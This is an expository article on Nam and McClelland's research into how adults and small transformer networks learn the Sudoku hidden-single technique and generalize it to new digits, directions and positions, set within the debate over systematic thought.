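# Andrew Nam and James McClelland on learning a reasoning procedure quickly and applying it beyond the training examples

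## The question and the Sudoku technique used to study it

Between 2021 and 2024, the psychologists Andrew Nam and James McClelland studied how people and artificial neural networks learn a reasoning procedure from a few similar examples, and whether these learners can then apply it to problems unlike those examples. Nam was then McClelland's doctoral student at Stanford University, and on his Stanford page he described the interest behind the work as "the ability to learn and apply rules and variables". Stanford lists McClelland as a professor of psychology. He was a founder of parallel distributed processing, a 1980s approach that explains thought as the joint activity of many simple connected units. Nam and McClelland reported their work in a preprint on human learners (2021), a study of small networks in two versions (October and December 2022), a workshop paper on networks (2023) and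 a journal article on the human learners (2024).

All of them use a Sudoku technique called the hidden single. They ask whether, for example, someone who has learned it only from puzzles in which the missing digit is a 3 and the place to look is a column can also find a missing 5 in a row. Adults who mastered the technique mostly could, but the networks handled such changes only after some kinds of training. The question matters to a debate about the mind that McClelland has taken part in since the 1980s.

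### The dispute over systematic thought

Reasoning systematically means applying a procedure in the same way to every case it covers, whatever the particular items are. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued that human thought is thoroughly systematic and that neural networks do not explain why. They were criticizing connectionism, the view that the mind works as a network of simple units whose connections change with experience, and McClelland's writings were among their targets.

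Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument starts from language. Any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone relying on a phrase book might know only one of these sentences, since each line can be learned without the rest. Native speakers can say both because they build sentences from parts. They know that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and that a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn then extended the argument to thoughts. If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, then anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and the mental representations behind these thoughts must have parts that can swap places. A system of symbols has such parts by design. On their view, a network could be designed to represent John's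 love for the girl without being able to represent the reverse. They allowed that the brain might be a network, but held that it would then merely implement a symbolic system, much as circuits implement a program.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the same side in *The Algebraic Mind*, where his case centred on rules over variables. Nam and McClelland (2021), in *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?*, illustrate the idea with an invented verb. English speakers given "mott" will produce "motted". On the symbolic account, they are using the rule "verb plus past gives verb plus -ed", which applies to anything labelled "verb", however new. Connectionists reply that no such rule has to be there from the start. An early network by David Rumelhart and McClelland learned from pairs of verb stems and past tenses by adjusting the strengths of its connections,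 and it extended the pattern to new verbs to some degree. This partial success did not satisfy the critics, who expected a mind with rules to treat all verbs alike.

Nam and McClelland depart from the old connectionist case by accepting that ordinary networks learn too slowly and generalize too narrowly to be good models of people. But they reject building in the missing structure as the remedy. A designer can make a network treat all Sudoku digits alike by giving every digit the same connection weights, but the network is then no use for KenKen, a puzzle in which digits are combined arithmetically. Likewise, a network wired for rows, columns and boxes cannot take up a new rule about diagonal neighbours. They propose treating systematic reasoning as "an acquired ability that depends on relevant experience". In *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization From a Brief Tutorial With Explanatory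 Feedback* (2024), Nam and McClelland are more conciliatory. They suggest that perhaps people do have built-in learning systems for near-universal abilities such as understanding language, while explicit reasoning of the Sudoku kind owes more to schooling.

On the built-in account, the mind treats digits, rows and columns as instances of a type from the outset, so a person who has learned the technique should do exactly as well with new digits, or in a new direction, as with the old ones. On the learning account, transfer may be perfect along one dimension and patchy along another, depending on what the learner has practised before. Nam and McClelland set up the test this way in 2021. It is somewhat lopsided, because patchy transfer counts against the built-in account, while perfect transfer fits both, since thorough learning could produce it. Fodor and Pylyshyn can also explain patchy transfer,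 because they separate what a mind can represent from how well it performs with limited memory and attention. A slower answer after a switch from columns to rows is therefore consistent with their view. The case for learning also needs evidence about which experience makes the difference to transfer.

Newer networks have changed the evidence, but the argument continues. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a long stream of small invented languages. For each language, the network received a few instructions paired with their meanings, shown as coloured circles, and had to interpret a new combination. Its connection weights stayed fixed during the test, so it could rely only on the examples in its current input, a process called in-context learning.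 Twenty-five people who did the same task gave exactly the right answer in 80.7 percent of cases. The most systematic version of the network was right every time when it gave its top-ranked answers, and Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

Researchers used to treat the abilities to combine familiar parts, produce novel sentences and learn from little data as evidence that the mind runs on symbols. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that this evidence no longer supports that inference, because neural networks now show comparable abilities. They still use symbols to describe the problems that a mind has to solve, but look to networks to explain how it solves them.

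Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) think the announcement came too early. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, they tested Lake and Baroni's most systematic network on 100 randomly generated queries in the same kind of language. It got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours, and 25 wrong under every assignment. Its training had covered rules that produce between two and eight circles, and it could not learn a rule that repeats a circle nine times, or even once.

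Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that testing behaviour does not address what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain. Suppose the minds in a population have a language with just four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four would produce the right behaviour, but it would not explain why every mind has all four sentences and none has only three. The objection also applies to the Sudoku studies, because they measure behaviour. A learner who succeeds with every new digit behaves systematically, but this does not show whether the learner manipulates symbols. The studies can still challenge the narrower claim that such behaviour is impossible unless someone builds in the structure beforehand.

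### How the hidden single works

A Sudoku grid has rows, columns and outlined boxes, each called a house, and every house must contain each digit exactly once. Nam and McClelland gave people the usual 9×9 grid with 3×3 boxes. They and their colleagues gave the networks a 6×6 grid, which uses the digits 1 to 6 and has boxes of two rows by three columns.

A digit is a candidate for an empty cell if it does not yet appear in that cell's row, column or box. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) defines a digit as a hidden single in a house (a row, column or box) if exactly one empty cell of the house has it as a candidate. The digit must then go in that cell. It is called hidden because the cell may have several candidates, and the solver can identify the right one only by ruling it out of the other cells in the house.

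In one sample problem from Nam, Abdool and colleagues (2022), *Achieving and Understanding Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Systematic Reasoning in Small-Scale Transformers*, the task is to work out whether a 3 must go in the goal cell at row 6, column 2. The grid below shows only the digits that matter for this problem, and column 2 is empty.

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
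|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3 | | | | | |
| **Row 2** | | | 4 | | | |
| **Row 3** | | | 3 | | | |
| **Row 4** | | | | 4 | | |
| **Row 5** | | | | | 3 | 4 |
| **Row 6** | | goal | | | | |

Column 2 must contain a 3. The 3 at row 1, column 1 shares the top left box with the first two cells of column 2, so neither of them can be a 3. The 3 at row 3, column 3 shares the middle left box with the cells in rows 3 and 4 and rules those out. The 3 at row 5, column 5 rules out the cell in row 5, because a row cannot hold two 3s. Only the goal cell remains, so it must be a 3.

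The 4 at row 2, column 3 again rules out the top two cells of column 2. The 4 at row 4, column 4 is in a box that does not include column 2, so it rules out only the column's cell in row 4. The 4 at row 5, column 6 likewise rules out only the cell in row 5. A 4 could still go at row 3, column 2, so based on the 4s alone, the goal cell could be a 4 but does not have to be.

The two digits each occur three times, and neither clashes with the goal cell, so somebody who counts digits or checks only the goal cell's own row, column and box cannot tell them apart. Nam and McClelland put such a pair in every practice and test puzzle they gave people. The target is the correct digit, and the distractor is a wrong digit that appears equally often. To tell which is which, the learner has to examine the other cells of the house. Abdool, Nam and McClelland (2023) explain in *Continual Learning and Out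 of Distribution Generalization in a Systematic Reasoning Task* that this combines two simpler skills: going through the cells of a house and checking whether a given cell can hold a given digit. The network studies train each skill as a separate task.

### What stays the same when the puzzle changes

Sudoku involves no arithmetic, so the digits serve only as names, and the same argument would hold if every 3 in the grid were a 5. Nam and McClelland cite an experiment by Brophy and Hahn in which replacing the digits with letters or arbitrary symbols did not significantly change how often people answered correctly.

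Rows and columns are also nearly interchangeable. Flipping a 9×9 grid across its diagonal turns rows into columns and produces another legal Sudoku, because the square boxes stay square. In the 6×6 grid, the principle of elimination still applies in both directions, but the flip is not exact. A column passes through three boxes with two cells in each, while a row passes through two boxes with three cells in each, so a single digit can rule out more cells of a row than of a column. A network trained on columns and then tested on rows therefore encounters a slightly different pattern of exclusions as well as a new direction.

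These equivalences let an experimenter choose exactly what will be new in a test. Out-of-distribution generalization is success on problems that differ, in a defined respect, from all the training examples of the same task. For example, an experimenter can train a learner on hidden singles whose target is 1, 2, 3 or 4 and test it on 5 and 6, or leave every column puzzle out of training and test on columns. If accuracy falls when only the digits have changed, the learner has tied the procedure to particular digits, since the logic is the same.

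An ordinary test on unseen puzzles is much less demanding. In 2022 Nam and colleagues wrote that only a network with Sudoku's symmetries built in had solved the game. Since then, *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* has reported a transformer that completes 97.5 percent of 150,000 held-out 9×9 grids, but it trained on 2.7 million puzzles with no digit or direction held back. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) covers these variations more directly, by adding copies of its 1,000 training puzzles with permuted digits and with rotated or reflected boards. This is sensible engineering, but an experimenter must avoid it when testing whether a learner can apply the procedure to variants it has not seen.

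"New" has a limited meaning here. A held-out digit is never the digit to be placed during training, but it can still appear elsewhere in the training grids. For people, it is new only within the experiment, because adults have years of practice substituting one number for another, in algebra for instance. Small networks are useful here because the experimenter knows every example they have received. With a large language model, as Nam and colleagues note, it is hard to tell what the training data covered, so a correct answer may reflect generalization or earlier exposure to the same kind of problem.

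### How a transformer learns the task

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, units such as words or digits, and produces more tokens one at a time. In the Sudoku studies, the input is the 36 cells of the grid, each with its row, column and content, plus a short text prompt. For a hidden single, the prompt names the technique, the goal cell, the house and the digit. The network then lists the other cells of the house with a yes or no for each, and ends with a yes or no for the goal cell.

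At every step, a mechanism called attention sets how much each available token contributes to the next output. To produce the correct "no" for row 2, column 2 in the example above, the network has to use the token that names the digit 3 and the grid cell at row 1, column 1, which contains a 3. The network also needs information about the order of the text tokens, which the designer supplies as a position encoding, a set of numbers that marks each token's place in the sequence. The choice of encoding made a large difference to generalization in the 2022 study.

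Training changes a network's weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. These studies trained the networks on batches of 192 examples. For each batch, a program compares the network's output with the correct sequence, calculates what small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. Each round of changes is called a gradient update, and each network went through tens of thousands of them.

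This process does not inherently favour a general rule. Weights that work only for the targets 1 to 4 reduce the training error just as well as weights that work for all six digits, and if 5 is never a target, no hidden-single example corrects how the network would handle it. People can also learn from an explanation in words, and Nam and McClelland began their experiment on human learners with such an explanation.

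## The experiment with people who had never played Sudoku

Nam and McClelland wanted to know whether adults could learn a general procedure from an explanation of a single puzzle. They therefore needed people who did not already know the technique and a lesson that never stated it in general terms.

People who had never played Sudoku were hard to find. According to the 2023 revision of their preprint, Nam and McClelland recruited 1,985 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person first tried a 4×4 Sudoku, for 25 cents minus a cent per wrong attempt, and then said how many Sudokus they had ever completed. Nam and McClelland excluded anyone who solved the puzzle or had completed a Sudoku before, which left 271 people with an average age of 39. These participants typically earned about $10 for 47 minutes' work, including a bonus for each puzzle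 they got right on the first try.

### A lesson without general rules

For each participant, the program randomly picked a row or column, a goal cell within it and a set of four digits. One person might get the eighth cell of column 7 and the digits 1, 3, 5 and 7. All of that person's tutorial and practice puzzles had the same goal cell, and the target and distractor always came from those four digits.

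The tutorial gave the rules of Sudoku in one sentence and then two warm-up exercises. It then went through the elimination for one target, say a 1, cell by cell. Colours marked the cells, and the participant had to click on the 1 that ruled out "the purple cell" before moving on. For the distractor, say a 7, the participant worked out which cells the 7s ruled out and saw that one cell besides the goal could still hold a 7. Participants were never told in the text that the method works for other digits, or in other rows and columns.

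In the 25 practice puzzles that followed, participants had unlimited time and attempts. After a wrong answer, they read an explanation of the error in that puzzle. For example, someone who entered a distractor 8 learned that an 8 could also go in the blue cell, because no 8 shared a row, column or box with it. After a correct first answer, they learned only that it was correct.

Participants had one attempt at each of the 64 test puzzles, with a two-minute limit and no explanations. The puzzles varied in digit set, direction (row or column) and position of the goal cell. Only one in 16 matched the practice puzzles in all these respects.

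### Inferring the strategy behind the answers

Besides the target and the distractor, every puzzle contained three digits that appeared once each in the highlighted row or column. The other four digits did not appear. Wrong answers therefore gave evidence of a person's strategy, and Nam and McClelland distinguished four classes of strategy by the digits a person chooses among.

| Strategy class | Digits the person chooses among | Expected accuracy |
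|---|---|---|
| Uninformed guess | All nine | 11.1% |
| Avoid direct contradictions | The six not yet in the highlighted row or column | 16.7% |
| Prevalent digits | The target and the distractor | 50% |
| Successful | The target only | 100% |

One answer cannot identify the strategy, since somebody who guesses between the target and the distractor is right half the time. Nam and McClelland therefore used a hidden Markov model, which describes a process that moves between unobservable states and leaves observable traces. Here the states are the four strategies and the traces are a person's 25 practice answers. For practice puzzle number *t*, the model predicts the mix of answers as

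P(answer) = **a** × **X**^(*t*−1) × **W** × **R**

where **a** holds the share of people who start with each strategy, and **X** the probabilities of switching from one strategy to another between puzzles. **R** gives the answers that each strategy produces, and **W** allows for slips. The model assumes that nobody goes back to a worse strategy. This reduces the possible sequences of strategies over 25 puzzles from more than a quadrillion to 3,276, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each sequence in light of the person's answers.

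In the fitted values for successful learners, someone using a successful strategy enters the target 95.5 percent of the time and the distractor 4.5 percent, while someone guessing between the two enters each 48.2 percent of the time. One correct answer favours the successful strategy by about two to one, and five in a row favour it by about 30 to one. A single distractor answer favours guessing by more than ten to one. Nam and McClelland placed a person's switch to a successful strategy at the first puzzle where the probability that they were using one passed 50 percent.

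### Who learned, and how fast

Of the 271 participants, 88 were solvers, meaning that their predicted accuracy exceeded 80 percent by the 25th practice puzzle. By the model's estimate, 35.2 percent of the solvers used a successful strategy from the first practice puzzle, 54.5 percent by the third and 94.3 percent by the tenth. These estimates depend on the probability cut-off, and were a few points lower in the 2021 preprint, where Nam and McClelland required a probability of 60 percent. With either cut-off, around 30 people seem to have had the method before they received any practice feedback, so they cannot have learned it from that feedback.

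Most of the other 183 noticed the two digits that appeared three times but never learned to tell them apart. According to the model, 80.3 percent of the non-solvers' answers by the end of practice were guesses between the target and the distractor. Another 22 people learned late and scored above 75 percent on the test. Counting them as successful would bring the total to 110, or about 41 percent.

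The screening probably lowered the success rate somewhat. According to the 2023 revision, 317 entrants said they had never completed a Sudoku, and the researchers dropped 46 of them only because they solved the 4×4 puzzle. Some may have forgotten an earlier game, but others were presumably quick novices, the people most likely to become solvers. Even if all 46 had become solvers, the rate would have risen only from 32 to 42 percent. We can still infer little about adults in general from this sample, because it leaves out everyone who had ever finished a Sudoku.

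Nam and McClelland also asked whether solvers changed strategy suddenly or gradually. A sudden change would suggest that people revise a rule, while a gradual one would look more like the small weight changes in a network. They simulated answers under both hypotheses, and the 2021 preprint reports a Bayes factor of 51.71 in favour of sudden change, meaning that the solvers' answers were about 52 times as likely if each person used one strategy at a time as they were under the best of several gradual models. The 2024 article assumes that each person used one strategy at a time. It is hard to be sure that the changes were sudden, since a gradual change over three or four puzzles would leave almost the same answers, and the preprint acknowledges that some solvers may have changed very quickly rather than all at once.

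### Transfer to new digits, directions and positions

Nam and McClelland detected no difference in the solvers' performance when the puzzles used a new set of digits. The evidence for no effect is stronger for speed than for accuracy. Over the first 16 test puzzles, the response times were about ten times as likely if new digits had no effect as if they had one, but the accuracy data were only twice as likely. New digits may therefore still have caused a small early loss of accuracy.

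Switching between rows and columns slowed solvers at first. In the first 16 test puzzles, they took 24.45 seconds on average to answer correctly after a switch, compared with 19.59 seconds without one, an increase of about 25 percent. Over the remaining 48 puzzles the difference shrank to 3.5 percent, and by the end it seems to have disappeared. The direction of the switch made no significant difference. Accuracy also dipped at first, to 85 percent, but the 95 percent credible interval for this effect includes zero. Nam and McClelland think the dip is real, because a pilot study found one of similar size with an interval that excluded zero.

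A new goal position slowed solvers by about 8 percent at first and 6 percent later. (The journal article misprints the first figure as 1.08 percent. Its estimate of 0.11 on a base-2 logarithmic scale means that response times were multiplied by about 1.08.) In the later puzzles, a new goal position also lowered accuracy from 95 to 93 percent. These effects may have little to do with the procedure itself. The practised cell was the goal in a quarter of the test puzzles, while any other cell was the goal in at most one in 32, so it made sense to look at the practised cell first.

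Analysing transfer only in people who had learned the technique was fair because the solver criterion used only the practice puzzles, which never varied in digit set, direction or goal position. Someone who had learned a trick that worked only for those digits in that column would have counted as a solver and then failed the test. This hardly ever happened, since 84 of the 88 solvers still had a predicted accuracy of at least 80 percent at the end of the test. However, participants still received feedback during the test, so some of the recovery after a change of direction may be new learning. The earliest test puzzles therefore give the cleanest evidence of transfer.

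In 2021, Nam and McClelland attributed the difference between digits and directions to what people practise at school. Algebra teaches students to put any number in place of another, but hardly anyone needs to turn a grid on its side. This explanation fits the data, though they proposed it after seeing the results. By 2024 they were less sure what the delay meant. Solvers may have had a fully abstract procedure and needed time to match it to the new display, or they may have learned a procedure for columns and adapted it to rows by analogy. Response times alone cannot show which of these happened.

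### What explanations contributed

After the test, participants solved one more puzzle and described their steps so that someone else could follow the steps. To compare clear cases, Nam and McClelland selected the 84 solvers who had stayed accurate, whom they call persistent solvers, and 84 people who had clearly been guessing between target and distractor. Nam and a paid master's student rated the descriptions independently. Among people who got this last puzzle right, 79 percent of the ratings for persistent solvers were "valid", compared with 12 percent for guessers. Neither rater judged any persistent solver's description plainly invalid.

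Persistent solvers who could describe the strategy clearly also showed slightly better transfer. The 60 whose descriptions both raters accepted got 95.2 percent of the test puzzles right, compared with 92.1 percent for the 20 whose descriptions were less clear. During practice, the clear describers had done worse, with 87.3 percent right compared with 91.8 percent for the rest. Nam and McClelland suggest that successful learners may have worked out an explicit strategy for themselves during the tutorial and practice. This would fit earlier findings that students learn more from worked examples when they fill in the missing steps.

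The reversal may also have arisen because participants saw explanations only after mistakes. The solvers who made more mistakes in practice therefore read more explanations, which could have helped them both describe the strategy and use it. In any case, the descriptions are weak evidence about the learning process, because people wrote them after solving dozens of puzzles. Nam and McClelland acknowledge that some people may have come up with a strategy only when asked for one, while others may have known the procedure so well that they left steps out.

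The larger gap in the evidence is that everyone received the same tutorial and the same kind of feedback. Without a group that learned from right-or-wrong feedback alone, we cannot tell from the experiment how much the explanations helped. In the preprint, Nam and McClelland predicted that most people would learn far more slowly without explanations, if at all, but said further research should confirm this.

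Corral and Carpenter (2024), in *Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation*, made this kind of comparison with different material. In six experiments, students learned to tell true experiments from studies with a flaw such as a lack of random assignment. Some students, chosen at random, saw only the correct answer for each example, while others also saw an explanation. Across all six experiments, students who had seen explanations classified about 67 percent of new examples correctly, compared with about 59 percent for the others. When the test came a week later, the difference was no longer statistically reliable. All the students had studied slides about the concepts beforehand, so the groups differed only in the feedback they received. Still, the results suggest that explanations moderately improve people's ability to apply a concept to new cases, though the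 benefit may fade. The Sudoku participants took their test right after practice, so their results don't show how long they would have kept the technique.

Whether instruction helps also depends on what people are learning. Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby found in *When instructions don't help* (2021) that knowing the best strategy helped people learn categories that follow a rule, but not categories that require them to integrate several kinds of information. The hidden single is easy to put into words, so explanations should help people learn it.

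### The link with schooling

At the end, participants reported their education and which of nine mathematics courses they had taken. Forty people had taken neither high-school algebra nor high-school geometry, and none of them was a solver. About 13 would have been if they had succeeded at the overall rate. Only 44 percent of the people who had taken both courses were solvers, according to the 2021 preprint.

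Total years of education mattered much less. Alone, they explained about 3 percent of the variation in how many of the 89 practice and test puzzles people solved. Adding algebra and geometry raised this to about 17 percent. When Nam and McClelland considered all nine courses together, algebra and geometry were each associated with solving almost ten more puzzles, and none of the other seven courses was reliably associated with the number solved. One of those seven was formal logic, which seems closer to Sudoku than geometry does. The estimate for logic is too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

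In the 2023 revision, Nam and McClelland suggest that mathematics classes give students practice in learning from explanations and in justifying their answers. That is plausible, but they did not assign the participants to courses. Students who already reason well are more likely to take geometry, and they would probably do better at Sudoku even without it. The course data were also self-reported. Algebra is standard in American high schools, so some people who ticked neither box may have been answering carelessly, and careless participants would also tend to guess at the puzzles. The questionnaire began with three attention checks, but people could continue even if they failed them.

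The preprint nevertheless put a lot of weight on schooling. It argued that if people had a built-in system for rapid learning and systematic reasoning, the ability to learn the technique should not be limited to a minority who had all taken some high-school mathematics. This does not follow for systematicity, because Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim about related thoughts does not predict how many people will master a puzzle in 25 attempts. Most of the people who failed never acquired the procedure, so they had nothing to generalize, and those who did acquire it generalized well. The low success rate is a better objection to the idea that everyone is equipped to learn such procedures quickly.

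Nam and McClelland became more cautious about their 2021 claim that systematic reasoning is an acquired ability. In the 2023 revision, they still write that their findings call into question the view that the ability is built in. But they present the idea that it is acquired as a possibility to explore, and they grant that differences in people's inclination to reason explicitly may have causes other than experience.

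In the 2024 article, Nam and McClelland take the objection about general ability seriously, citing evidence that people who reason well about several relations at once tend to score well on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Hidden singles require this kind of reasoning because the solver has to relate several copies of a digit to several empty cells. Nam and McClelland rated their puzzles at 4 on a complexity scale that Lee, Goodwin and Johnson-Laird developed for Sudoku. In Lee and colleagues' own study, novices reached an average level of 2.8 and a maximum of 4. Many of Nam and McClelland's participants may therefore have failed because the puzzles required them to keep track of too much at once.

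Nam and McClelland propose that schooling and cognitive control, the ability to manage several demands in pursuit of a goal, reinforce each other. They point out that intelligence scores rose dramatically during the twentieth century, which many researchers attribute partly to the spread of education. However, some studies find that training working memory directly does not improve performance on other tasks. The proposal is more believable than the 2021 claim but harder to test with a survey, because geometry and puzzle-solving would be correlated whichever influence came first. To separate the two influences, an experimenter would have to choose what learners practise before they meet the technique, which is impractical with adults who left school years ago but easy with a neural network.

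## Networks trained on the technique and its component skills together

Nam and McClelland first compared their human learners with the recurrent relational network, which Palm, Paquet and Winther designed for Sudoku and introduced in *Recurrent Relational Networks* (2017). It links each of the 81 cells to every other cell in its row, column and box. The cells repeatedly exchange numerical messages over these links, and all the links use the same connection weights, so whatever the network learns about one cell applies to the others.

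### Symmetry built in by the designer

For the 2021 preprint, Nam and McClelland trained this network on puzzles that varied as little as one participant's practice puzzles. The trained networks solved nearly every puzzle with a new goal cell or a new direction. They solved none with new digits, although new digits had given the human solvers no detectable trouble. This is probably because the right answer in training was always one of the same four digits, so the networks learned never to choose the other five.

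Nam and McClelland then made the network share weights across digits as well, and this version transferred to new digits too. It matched the solvers' accuracy after training on 25 distinct puzzles, the same number people had in practice, whereas the original network needed 300. But it still required 40,000 presentations, about 1,600 for each puzzle. The comparison with people is uneven because they had a tutorial, explanations and decades of other learning, while the network had no prior learning and received only the correct answers.

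Nam and McClelland used their KenKen example to argue that building in this kind of symmetry ties a network to one game. Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026) make a better case for the approach in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*. Their network represents all digits by the same vector and keeps track of them in separate slots, so swapping digits in a puzzle swaps them in the same way in the answer. After training only on 9×9 grids, it solved 95.46 percent of 4×4 grids. Two similar models without this symmetry, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model, solved none, although they had solved 64 and 72 percent of the 9×9 grids. The models also encode cell positions differently, so the symmetry may not account for the whole gap. The symmetric network solved no 16×16 grids, though it filled in about half of the empty cells correctly.

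Freinschlag and colleagues also trained their design on mazes, where it solved 88.8 percent. They switched the symmetry off because a wall and a starting point are not interchangeable. A design with built-in symmetry is therefore less limited to one game than Nam and McClelland suggested. But the researchers decided when the symmetry should apply, whereas a person learning a new puzzle has to work out whether its digits are interchangeable.

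### A transformer that starts without Sudoku's rules

In 2022, Nam and colleagues used a small three-layer transformer with no built-in links between cells, so it had to learn from examples which cells constrain each other.

Nam and McClelland trained the network on hidden singles and two component tasks. In the full-house task, the network goes through the other cells of a house, outputs whether each is filled, then gives a final yes or no for the proposed digit. In the can-contain task, which the paper calls Naked Single, it outputs whether a given cell can hold a given digit.

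This example uses the sample grid shown earlier, with the goal cell at row 6, column 2 and the column as the house to inspect. The table gives the full correct output for the digit 3 and, for comparison, the output for a 4.

| Line of output | Proposed digit 3 | Proposed digit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 2 | no | no |
| Row 2, column 2 | no | no |
| Row 3, column 2 | no | yes |
| Row 4, column 2 | no | no |
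| Row 5, column 2 | no | no |
| Solution | yes | no |

Each "no" above the last line means that the cell cannot hold the digit, and a single "yes" in those lines makes the final answer "no".

Nam and colleagues tested whether the network needed to write out these steps. They trained some networks to answer immediately after the prompt, using 50,000 hidden singles from the full range of puzzles. These networks got 87.8 percent of new puzzles right, compared with 99.9 percent for networks that produced the whole sequence. Nam and colleagues concluded that one pass through the network is not enough to learn the technique. This is a reasonable conclusion about a three-layer network, but a deeper one might learn to answer in one pass. The written steps also gave the network more to learn from, because every puzzle came with six correct answers instead of one. The experiment does not separate this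 advantage from the benefit of extra computation.

### Transfer to new rows, columns and digits

The main experiment used full sequences throughout. Nam and colleagues held back some hidden singles from training in one of three ways.

| Held out | Hidden singles in training | Hidden singles in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | Four of the six rows | The other two rows |
| Columns | No column puzzles | Column puzzles only |
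| Digits | Four of the six digits proposed | The other two digits proposed |

For each hold-out, Nam and colleagues trained three groups of ten networks. The first group learned the technique alone, from 110,000 hidden singles. The second learned the technique and its two component tasks together from the start, using 50,000 hidden singles and 30,000 examples of each component task. The third used the same mixture but trained only on the components for the first 20,000 of its 70,000 gradient updates. The component examples came from the whole range of possibilities, including the rows, columns and digits that the researchers had held out of the hidden singles.

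Networks trained only on the technique barely beat chance (50 percent for a yes-or-no answer) on all three kinds of held-out puzzle. Training on the component skills as well produced strong transfer to new rows and columns, especially when the networks learned those skills first. Transfer to columns was slightly less complete but more impressive, because these networks had never seen a hidden single in a column. The networks that transferred well also got the intermediate steps right, so they were not using a shortcut to reach correct answers.

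More practice on the technique does not explain the improvement. Each update used 192 examples of every task in training, so training on everything together added examples of the component skills but no more hidden singles than training on the technique alone. The components-first networks were trained on fewer hidden singles.

Held-out digits were the exception, with accuracy staying around 50 percent however the networks were trained, although one of the ten networks that learned all the tasks together did generalize well.

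### Why the networks failed on new digits

Nam and colleagues first examined the networks' written steps. The networks listed the right cells, and their final answers agreed with the preceding steps. They made errors only at empty cells, where they had to decide whether the proposed digit could go there.

Nam and colleagues also examined the networks' attention, using versions of a puzzle that differed only in the names of the digits. They made these by raising every digit by one and turning 6 into 1. When the proposed digit was a 3, which had been in training, the network attended to the 3 that ruled out the empty cell, but when the digit was a held-out 4, the network did not attend to the 4 in the same place.

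This was puzzling, because the networks could already check a cell for a 4 in the can-contain task. Nam and colleagues traced the problem to a difference between the prompts. In their sample prompts for the hidden single and full-house tasks, the proposed digit is the eleventh token, after the technique, the goal cell and the house. The can-contain prompt leaves these out, so the digit is the third token. The networks had learned to check for a 4 when it was the third token, but had never needed to when it was the eleventh. The full-house prompts included 4s as the eleventh token, but that task only required the networks to say whether each cell was filled.

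Nam and colleagues tested this explanation by adding null tokens to the can-contain prompt until the digit was in the same position in all three tasks. They also added four cells to check so that the outputs were equally long. Accuracy on held-out digits rose to 94.4 percent, or 91.7 percent if every step had to be right. Adding the extra cells without the null tokens left accuracy near 50 percent, so the longer output alone cannot explain the improvement.

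Padding is not much use as a general remedy because someone has to know in advance which tokens should line up. The first version of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Algorithmic Reasoning Through Curriculum Learning*, by Nam, Abdool and colleagues, stopped at padding. For the December version, they returned to the original prompts and changed how the network represents position. The standard scheme adds a fixed pattern of numbers to each token according to its place in the sequence, so the network can easily learn a rule such as "use the eleventh token".

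One alternative was ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, which Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, had designed to help language models handle longer texts than those they trained on. It gives tokens no position numbers at all, and instead reduces attention to distant tokens. When the network processes token *i*, the score for an earlier token *j* is

score = **q**ᵢ · **k**ⱼ − *m*(*i* − *j*)

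where **q**ᵢ · **k**ⱼ measures how relevant token *j* is to token *i*, and *m* is a constant that determines how quickly attention fades with distance. Nothing in this formula marks a token as the third or the eleventh. The network can still find the proposed digit by its context, for example because it follows the word "digit". With ALiBi, accuracy on held-out digits reached 95.5 percent.

The other alternative was sorted random labels, from Li and McClelland's *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks* (2022). Each token receives a random whole number, and the numbers always increase along the sequence. The first three tokens might be labeled 4, 9 and 15 in one example and 2, 3 and 11 in the next. The network can still use the labels to order the tokens, but it can't rely on a particular number always marking the same position. This brought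 accuracy to 92.3 percent.

Padding, ALiBi and random labels each raised accuracy from about 50 percent to over 90. They have little in common except that each removes or weakens the effect of the mismatch between the prompts, so the mismatch is a convincing explanation for the low accuracy. Transfer was still possible despite the mismatch, since one network succeeded without any remedy.

Later work has found similar problems in other tasks. Yudin (2026), in *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic*, trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. They were right 99 percent of the time when the sum was at the start of the text, but less than 1 percent when filler shifted it by eight characters. Training with sums in varied positions restored accuracy to about 97 percent or more across most of the range covered in training.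 This supports a prediction by Nam and colleagues that large language models should have less of this problem, because the texts they learn from vary naturally in length. But ALiBi did not help here, and the best encoding evidently depends on the task. Yudin's network with ALiBi failed to learn even the basic task, reaching 21 percent accuracy. *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) reports that transformers with no explicit position encoding generalized best to new distances between tokens, ahead of ALiBi and another common scheme.

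### From attention maps to causes

Changing the prompts made the errors disappear, which is a much more direct test of their cause than the attention maps that suggested the changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes experiments by Jain and Wallace in which very different attention patterns led to the same predictions. It also cites Serrano and Smith, who found that removing tokens with high attention often made little difference. When a network ignores the relevant 4 and fails, the missing attention may therefore be the cause or a side effect of something else.

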